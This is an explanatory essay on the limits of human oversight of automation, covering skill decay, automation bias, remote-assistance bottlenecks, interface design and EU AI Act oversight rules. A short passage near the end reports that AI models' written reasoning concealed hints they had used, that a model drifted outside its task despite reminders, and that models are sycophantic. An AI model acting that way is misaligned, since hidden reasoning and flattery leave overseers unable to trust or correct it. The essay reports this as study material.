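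Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any effect may have worn off. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest decline. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the intervals overlap. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced ones had many months of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss.

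The Polish arrangement is more relevant to the fifth premise, because a plant operator has to step in during a week when the software is otherwise running the plant, without several months of manual work first.

Bainbridge's concern about later generations has even less evidence behind it in this field. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the past records of only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, and treats that evidence as an early signal.

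### Losing track of the situation

An operator with all the necessary skill can still lack what researchers call *situation awareness*, which is knowledge of what the plant is doing. It includes noticing the important facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. An operator can lose this awareness in minutes, whereas skill takes months or years to fade.

Bainbridge described how operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions about the process, which the raw readings alone did not provide. An operator who suddenly has to take over from software starts without them.

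In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task people handed to automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work under normal conditions. When the automation failed, those who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Performance and awareness were most likely to suffer when automation chose actions as well as gathering and analysing information. At the chemical plant, this is the difference between software that displays how fast the vessel is heating and software that decides how far to open the steam valve.

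Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how far this applies to real work. They tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test because it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also argued that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the original finding.

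The trade-off is therefore well supported in simpler tasks but unsettled in control rooms. Licensed operators work in crews, know their plant well and have many displays to consult, which might protect them from the trade-off. Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather, apparently because the autopilot was handling it. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, because they didn't have to fly by hand at the same time.

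### When advice changes people's judgement

Machine advice can mislead people who are alert, practised and looking directly at the evidence. In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy tested 30 airline pilots who used a computer program to reroute flights around bad weather. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the program worked out the consequences, such as the fuel needed. In another, pilots stated what they wanted from a route and the program searched for one. A third version suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

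The program's model overstated the certainty of the weather forecast, so in some situations it recommended a poor route. Pilots who received the suggestion at the start tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept it. They could have worked out a better route, as pilots with the other versions often did. The program is now outdated, but the experiment isolates an effect of the advice's timing, which doesn't depend on the program being primitive.

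Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested the same problem on a much larger scale in 2025. Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

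*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how AI predictions affected participants' ability to tell emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

A drop of more than 100 per cent is possible because the measure is the difference between two average ratings. If participants without AI rate emergencies 7 and other patients 4 on average, the gap is 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens it to 4.8. A 100 per cent decline reduces it to zero, so both groups of patients get the same average rating. A 120 per cent decline makes it −0.6, so participants worry slightly more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

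Working alone, participants easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. They had the knowledge that operators are assumed to have in premise 4, but seeing a wrong prediction was enough to stop them from using it. The annotations made little difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Telling operators to check the evidence may therefore not be enough, since these participants had it in front of them.

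As in the comparisons of formulas with clinicians, an average would hide the harm done by misleading predictions. If 95 per cent of predictions were accurate and improved judgement by 60 per cent, while the other 5 per cent were misleading and worsened it by 108 per cent, judgement would still improve by about 52 per cent overall. A hospital that looked only at this figure would miss the cases in which patients most needed nurses to disagree with the system.

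Most participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would respond, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. Unlike the response teams in the New Jersey hospitals, participants couldn't visit the bedside. The researchers also chose cases to include very misleading predictions, so the study doesn't show how often a nurse would encounter one.

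### When everyone needs help at once

Operators also need time. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when unhurried but were much less effective under pressure. The crew of Qantas flight 32 had about 50 minutes for their checklists, while the pilots of the 737 MAX had seconds between each time MCAS pushed the nose down and the next. Operators are also limited when a few of them supervise many machines and one event affects all the machines.

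On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its worst, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that staff responses were delayed, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

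Waymo did not publish the number of staff or the waiting times, but a hypothetical fleet shows how such a jam can develop. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every five hours, and ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. The workers receive 200 requests an hour and can answer 600, so they are busy a third of the time. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car need help every 20 minutes. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, which together make the 600 requests an hour that the workers can answer. The other 800 are stopped, and the average wait is 80 minutes. Keeping up with requests from all 1,000 moving cars would take at least 50 workers.

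Even if every worker in this example is skilled, alert and right every time, there can be too few of them, because anomalies do not always arrive independently. A manager who set staffing by the average number of requests would have had plenty of people on every day except the one when many requests came at once. A human driver in each car would have avoided this staffing limit, though human drivers were stuck too, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

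The remote staff were also answering nearly the same question repeatedly. Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. One fact about the ecology could replace thousands of separate confirmations. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another. Staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

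The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A remote operator who loses the connection to a car cannot intervene. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut power and communications and block roads, so a fix that deals only with dark traffic lights would solve a small part of the problem.

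### Can automation weaken operators and still make work safer?

Accidents can become rarer even as operators get worse at taking over. Suppose the plant's operators take over 40 times a year and fail 2 per cent of the time, which gives 0.8 failures a year. Better software cuts the takeovers to two a year, but the operators are now out of practice and fail 10 per cent of the time. Each takeover is five times as likely to fail, but the plant has only 0.2 failures a year. With fewer than 0.8 takeovers a year, the plant would be safer than it was originally even if the operators failed every time. This assumes that the software correctly handles the start-ups it now runs and that the remaining failures are no more serious than the old ones.

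Flying appears to fit this pattern, since it became much safer as airlines automated. Fatal airline accidents per flight have fallen by about 90% since 1970. Better engines, weather information and air traffic control also contributed, but the record makes it hard to argue that automation's effect on pilots outweighs its benefits.

Colonoscopy gives similar evidence. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals, in which adenoma detection rose at the centres that received AI devices, whatever the doctor's skill level. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a separate analysis of American health records that linked AI-assisted colonoscopy to nearly half the previous rate of cancers appearing between examinations. That analysis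 compared AI with earlier practice, so other improvements may have helped. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection prevents bowel cancer. Both American studies measured results with AI in use, so they don't show how well the same doctors would work without it.

Practice can protect some skills. *Flying the Needles* recommends hand-flying training, or letting long-haul pilots also fly short routes. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or use simulators where that isn't practical. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes obstacles to practice, including restrictive company policies and pilots' worry that flight monitoring will flag their mistakes. It also reports declining skills even among experienced instructors, though a survey of opinion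 is weaker evidence than a simulator test.

Hollnagel and Dekker doubt that more training of the usual kind will solve the problem. They criticise human factors, the field that studies how to fit work and machines to people, for using training, procedures, design and automation to make people behave more predictably. They compare the field to Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit an iron bed. In their view, people fill the gaps in a design by varying what they do, so remedies that suppress this ability can make the original problem worse. The field ends up imagining a worker who complies most of the time and becomes creative when necessary.

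Bainbridge had made a similar point about training people to follow instructions and then relying on them for intelligence. The nuclear crews who let conditions worsen until a procedure specified what to do are a plausible example. But Hollnagel and Dekker give no measurements of how much harm the usual remedies do, and one of their cases favours training. They blame the 737 MAX crashes partly on the belief that pilots moving from older 737s needed no extra training, and the FAA required simulator sessions before the aircraft returned to service.

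Their criticism is stronger as an objection to what training covers. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general strategies on unfamiliar problems, even if the trainer knew the answer. She also expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training. A plant with two takeovers a year gives its operators almost no practice, so its managers would have to pay for simulator time to prepare them for events that rarely appear in the plant's records.

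## Designing for situations nobody foresaw

Training can prepare operators for some surprises, and designers can limit the damage from an incomplete model. They can restrict a system to conditions they understand, show operators the physical laws the process has to obey, make the automation easier to work with, and test it together with the people who will use it. Each approach still depends on assumptions about the environment and can fail where those assumptions are wrong.

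### Narrowing the environment

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. For a driverless taxi, it might be certain streets in one city, below a certain speed and without snow. The system needs a fallback for when conditions go outside the domain, which is usually to hand control to a person or bring itself to a safe state, such as parked at the kerb.

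Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, write that automation has done well where designers could describe and control the setting, as with driverless trains. But limiting a system to such a setting protects people only if something keeps the system there. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the official investigation, which found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and that the design let the driver use Autopilot in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance. Tesla had described the limits but relied on the driver to stay within them.

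Engineers can make the system check its own limits, but the check may depend on the part that has failed. In February 2009, a Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground. Boeing's procedures advised against using the associated autothrottle for landing when a flight set out with this fault. The autothrottle used the false height and reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people. Feary and Roth note that the crew knew about the faulty altimeter but did not realise how its readings would affect the autothrottle. A second altimeter on the first officer's side was working, so comparing the two could have shown that the autothrottle was outside its domain.

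Suppose engineers at the chemical plant allow the start-up software to run only when the feed tank is above 5 °C, the heater works and the original pump is installed. The software can check the tank's temperature if the thermometer works. It can test the heater by measuring how quickly the vessel warms, but only by assuming the flow that the original pump delivers. It can look up the pump in the maintenance records if the crew filled them in. The engineers also had to think of the pump before they could list it as a condition. This description of the domain is itself a model of the environment, and it has the same qualification problem as the model it is supposed to protect.

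It is still an easier model to build, because the system only has to recognise that something is wrong and doesn't have to work out what to do about it. The fallback can then be the same for many different problems. It has to be fast enough, though:

time to notice + time to reach safety < time until harm

Suppose a fault heats the plant's vessel by 2 °C a minute from 150 °C, and the contents become dangerous at 180 °C, which takes 15 minutes. If the vessel would keep warming at that rate for 4 minutes after the steam valve closes, somebody or something has to notice the fault and close the valve within 11 minutes.

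The fallback also relies on a model of what is safe. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a side impact, but the software's model did not include a person under the car.

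### Showing operators what has to be true

Designers usually choose what to put on a control room screen by listing possible faults and displaying what operators need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, point out that this cannot work for faults nobody listed. They propose displaying the relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly, so that any fault appears as a relationship that no longer holds. Since nobody can know in advance which relationship will break, the display has to include all those that matter to the plant's goals, and every variable in each of them.

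To find these relationships, designers describe the plant at several levels, in what Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. The table shows one for a tank that supplies warm water, a simplified version of a laboratory simulation called DURESS.

| Level | What it describes | The water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 0.5 kg of water a second at 40 °C |
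| Abstract function | The laws and flows behind it | Balances of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The processes involved | Pumping, storing and heating water |
| Physical function | The equipment and its settings | Pump on, valve 60 per cent open, heater at 63 kW |
| Physical form | Where things are and how they look | The heater is at the base of the tank |

Moving down a level shows how the system does something, and moving up shows why. An operator who sees that the water is too cold can look at the energy balance, then at the heating process, and then at the heater, without checking every valve in the plant.

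The balances say that water and heat have to go somewhere. Let *M* be the mass of water in the tank and *E* its heat content. Water flows in at a rate *F*₁ and temperature *T*₁, and out at a rate *F*₂ and temperature *T*₂. The heater supplies power *Q*, and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.19 kJ. Then

d*M*/d*t* = *F*₁ − *F*₂

d*E*/d*t* = *Q* + *cF*₁*T*₁ − *cF*₂*T*₂

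If 0.5 kg of water enters each second at 10 °C and leaves at 40 °C, the heater has to supply 4.19 × 0.5 × 30, or about 63 kW.

Suppose a contractor has drilled into the tank, a fault that no designer had listed. The flow meters still show 0.5 kg a second going in and out, but the level gauge shows the stored water falling by 3 kg a minute. The mass balance no longer holds, which suggests that water is leaving by a route the meters don't cover. A faulty level gauge could produce the same pattern, so the operator may have to check the tank for a leak.

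The energy balance can also distinguish the larger pump from a faulty heater. With a larger pump and colder weather, 0.6 kg of water might enter each second at 5 °C. The heater's 63 kW would then warm it only to 30 °C, but the water would still carry away all 63 kW. A faulty heater that delivered only 42 kW would also leave the usual flow of water at 30 °C, but the water would carry away 21 kW less than the controls show. An operator who saw only the outlet temperature couldn't tell the two cases apart.

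Software can do this subtraction as well as a person can, and a plant that measures these quantities should have an alarm based on it. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that control theorists had already designed automatic systems of this kind. They also described a program that found faults in electronic circuits by comparing expected and actual values, without a list of known faults. Their own proposal left the diagnosis to the operator. The alarm would show that 21 kW was missing, but somebody would still have to find out whether the cause was the heater, its power supply or a bad thermometer.

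The display should let people see a problem without doing the arithmetic, so that they can use the balances under pressure. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Brunswik in which people judged an object's size either by eye or by calculation. More of those who calculated got it exactly right, but their answers varied more than ten times as much as the estimates made by eye. A display might therefore join the inflow and outflow with a line that is vertical when they are equal and tilts when they are not.

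This approach rests on safer assumptions than most, because energy is still conserved after a pump is replaced. But it detects only what the displayed laws rule out. If somebody filled the feed tank with the wrong liquid, and it had a similar density and heat capacity, both balances would still hold. The approach is also harder to use where behaviour depends on people's intentions, because there is no obvious equivalent of an energy balance for cases like the lorry driver who expected a shuttle to reverse. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bennett and Flach, 2019), a review of more than thirty years' work, found that the method had greatly improved performance where physical laws govern the work, but that researchers had largely ignored settings driven by intentions.

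### What the trials found

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, tested the idea on a version of DURESS with two tanks, two pumps, two heaters and eight valves. Two groups of eight engineering students ran it for about 25 hours per person. One group saw a diagram of the equipment, and the other also saw graphics of the mass and energy balances. After 60 trials, the researchers varied how quickly the equipment responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower. Students who saw the balances took 24 per cent longer to finish than before, and those who didn't took 43 per cent longer.

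Comparing these increases was important because better performance alone does not show that a display helps people adapt. Earlier trials had found that people handled unfamiliar faults better with ecological displays, but a display that helps with everything would produce the same result. In a second experiment, all 16 students had the balance graphics. Completion times rose by 33 per cent when the researchers kept changing the scales on those graphics, but by only 14 per cent when they kept changing the scales for individual pieces of equipment, which suggests that the students were relying on the balances. In the first experiment, two of the eight students without the graphics also adapted well, because they had worked out simple formulas for setting the heaters.

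These were students dealing with slower or faster equipment, a mild kind of surprise. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested six licensed crews in a full simulator of the type of nuclear plant they worked in. Crews used the plant's traditional displays, an improved version, or ecological displays. They could follow written procedures in half of the scenarios, but in the other half the procedures did not solve the problem. An expert scored each crew against a solution prepared in advance.

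The ecological displays helped operators only in the minutes before the first alarm of an unanticipated event, when the task was to notice that something was wrong. After the alarm, when operators had to deal with the event, the displays made little difference, although the theory predicted that they would help there too. The effect accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Six crews are too few to measure it precisely, but the finding is useful because noticing an unfamiliar fault early leaves more time to deal with it.

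The crews had about seven hours' training with the new displays, so lack of practice may explain part of the result. *The effect of display type on process control performance* (2009) reports another trial in which ecological displays also supported fast detection, but operators did not fully master them after short training.

When automation gives advice, operators have to judge the advice as well as the plant. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, asked 16 people to supervise a simulated air traffic system that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. Some of its advice relied on wrong aircraft positions. A display that explicitly linked each aircraft to its danger zone helped people find these errors in complex traffic. But it also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation, whether or not there was an error. A better view of the process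 might therefore lead operators who already override too often to make even more needless overrides.

Borst and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Catherine Burns. People noticed faults fastest when related information was spread across the display, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it was closely integrated. That is almost the reverse of the nuclear result. Together, the trials support showing operators the balances, but they don't show that any one display is best at every stage of an anomaly.

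A good interface also can't make up for problems in the rest of the job. Naikar and Elix argue that designers have to plan displays, teams, training and automation together. An operator who sees that the energy balance holds may still do nothing if the plant's rules forbid touching the steam valve during a start-up.

### Making the automation a workable partner

Operators also need to understand and direct the automation itself. *Observability* is how easily they can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The 737 at Amsterdam had poor observability because the cockpit showed the same label for two autothrottle behaviours, and the crew would have expected the one that wasn't active. *Directability* is how easily operators can change what the automation is doing without switching it off. The 737 MAX had poor directability because its pilots couldn't stop MCAS for good without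 losing their own electric control of the stabiliser.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues, sets out what automation would need in order to work in a team with people. The examples in the table apply these challenges to the chemical plant.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint work | The software warns the operator before it abandons the agreed plan |
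| Model what others are doing | It takes into account that the operator is busy with another vessel |
| Be predictable | It responds in the same way to the same readings |
| Be directable | The operator can set an upper limit on the steam valve |
| Reveal its status and intentions | It displays that it will open the valve in two minutes, and why |
| Interpret others' signals | It treats repeated closing of the valve as disagreement |
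| Negotiate goals | It offers a slower start-up when speed conflicts with safety |
| Plan collaboratively | It revises the plan with the operator as conditions change |
| Help manage attention | It holds back minor alarms during a critical step |
| Keep the cost of coordination down | It doesn't ask for approval of every small adjustment |

MCAS failed the sixth of these on Lion Air flight 610, where it kept pushing the nose down even though the captain reversed it more than twenty times.

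In 2004 the few programs that could discuss a plan in ordinary language worked only on narrow subjects, so interpreting signals and negotiating goals looked especially hard. Current AI agents can do both. They can explain a proposed step, accept a new goal during a task and ask about unclear instructions. It is less certain that their explanations are accurate or that they will keep following a correction.

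In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models' written reasoning mentioned using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about 25 per cent of the time. The written reasoning of the much newer Claude Mythos 5 was also unreliable in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. In Anthropic's replays, reminders to stay within the task soon lost their effect.

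In Anthropic's 2026 study of how people use its coding agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This looks like a reasonable way to divide attention, with people stepping in when something seems wrong instead of approving everything. But the records can't show how many mistakes users missed, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change more easily than a plant operator can.

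The examples so far involve one person and one machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises most models of human-automation interaction for assuming this arrangement, since several teams and many machines may respond to a wildfire or a pandemic, with people taking over parts of one another's jobs as events require. An agent that works well with one operator could cause trouble if it gave two operators different accounts of the same fault.

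Designers can also build a critiquing system, which waits for the person to propose a plan and then points out problems with it. At the plant, the operator might enter a plan to hold the steam back for ten minutes, and the software might warn that the vessel will cool below the temperature the reaction needs. If the software is wrong because it has no record of the new pump, the operator has at least already thought about the problem. In the flight-planning experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots explored fewer alternatives when the computer suggested a route at the start. In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a critiquing program with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood. Those who used it made fewer errors than a comparison group, and it seemed to help somewhat even on a case that its knowledge did not fully cover.

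A critic still depends on its own model of a good plan being right, and it is little help to an operator who has no idea what to do. Language models also tend to agree with people. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Most of the questions were about personal behaviour, and models may be more critical of a technical plan, but designers should test this before they rely on a model to object.

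### Testing people and automation together

It is hard to predict from the design alone whether any of these measures will help. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the experiment with nursing students, recommend *joint activity testing*, which measures how well people and a machine perform together on cases ranging from ones the machine handles easily to ones it gets badly wrong.

Suppose the chemical plant's owners want to test software that advises operators during start-up. They recruit 20 operators from several plants and prepare 30 simulated start-ups. Ten are well within the software's competence envelope, ten are near the edge, and ten are beyond it. Each operator does half the cases in each group with the software's advice and half without, and the owners rotate the cases so that each one is done equally often with and without advice. The table gives invented results, as percentages of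 correct decisions.

| Cases | Software alone | Operators alone | Operators with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well within competence | 100% | 85% | 96% |
| Near the edge | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Beyond competence | 10% | 60% | 25% |

Near the edge, the operators and the software do better together than either does alone. Beyond it, the software's advice misleads operators who would have been right more than half the time without it. Each of the operators' figures is based on 100 decisions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 48 points for that 35-point drop. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same people and cases appear many times.

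As in the nurse study, an average would hide this drop. If 95 per cent of real start-ups are well within the software's competence, 4 per cent are near the edge and 1 per cent are beyond it, operators would be right about 95 per cent of the time with the software and 84 per cent without it.

The owners could then try a different design, in which operators see the energy balance and enter their own plan before the software comments. Suppose that in a second test operators are right in 94 per cent of the easy cases, 82 per cent of those near the edge and 55 per cent of those beyond it. Their average accuracy falls by nearly 2 points. But in 1,000 start-ups, the new design would add 19 errors in easy cases and prevent 3 in the hardest. If each error costs £2,000 in delay in an easy case and £50,000 in damage in one of the hardest, the change saves £112,000 overall.

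This kind of test depends on somebody writing cases that are beyond the software's competence. An outside team can look for cases the designers missed, though it can't include ones that nobody has thought of. Feary and Roth recommend searching systematically for plausible complications, such as several faults that interact or a sensor that fails during an emergency, because analysts otherwise tend to screen out unusual combinations too early. The results show how steeply performance falls as cases get harder, which gives some indication of how the software will handle surprises in general, even though the actual surprises will differ from the test cases.

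Another difficulty is that people in a test expect trouble. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues) cites research showing that pilots who can handle a fault in routine training may struggle when the same fault takes them by surprise. In the plant's test, a third of the cases are of a kind the software usually gets wrong, so operators would soon learn to distrust it. A more realistic test would hide a few hard cases among many ordinary ones, but it would need far more simulator time.

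Woltjer and colleagues put 22 airline crews through scripted surprises in a flight simulator and analysed each crew and its automation as one system. Ten crews faced a lightning strike that left the automatic thrust control working only in certain modes. The researchers had invented this failure, so the aircraft's manuals did not mention it. Crews did better when they kept switching between immediate tasks, such as holding their speed, and larger decisions, such as where to land. A test can therefore record how people and automation reach a decision as well as whether the decision is correct, which would help designers find out what to change.

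### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some that act as safety components in water or electricity supply. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

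Most of these duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Aircraft and cars remain under their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

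The rules come closest to securing the means to act, because they require both a way to override the system and the authority to use it. They do less to maintain skill, since they make training compulsory but neither article requires operators to keep practising the task by hand. The pilot studies suggest that recent practice matters. The rules do least to ensure that overseers have enough time. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for each decision, so a company could train its overseers well and still have too few of them during a power cut.

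Dobbe writes that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, the ability to act, the ability to observe the process, and a model of it. Human controllers also need to understand how the AI behaves. Article 14 contains a good deal about understanding the AI but much less about understanding the process it controls. The plant operator could know the software's limits perfectly and still make the wrong decision if nobody had told them about the pump.

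The article also doesn't require evidence that overseers catch the system's errors. Awareness of over-reliance may not prevent it, since the nursing students followed misleading predictions even when the screen showed evidence that the predictions were wrong. When the Act was still a proposal, critics cited by Dobbe warned that oversight rules could become a rubber stamp and leave front-line staff blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A joint test would help show whether a particular overseer can catch the system's errors, and regulators could ask for the results before accepting a person as a safeguard.
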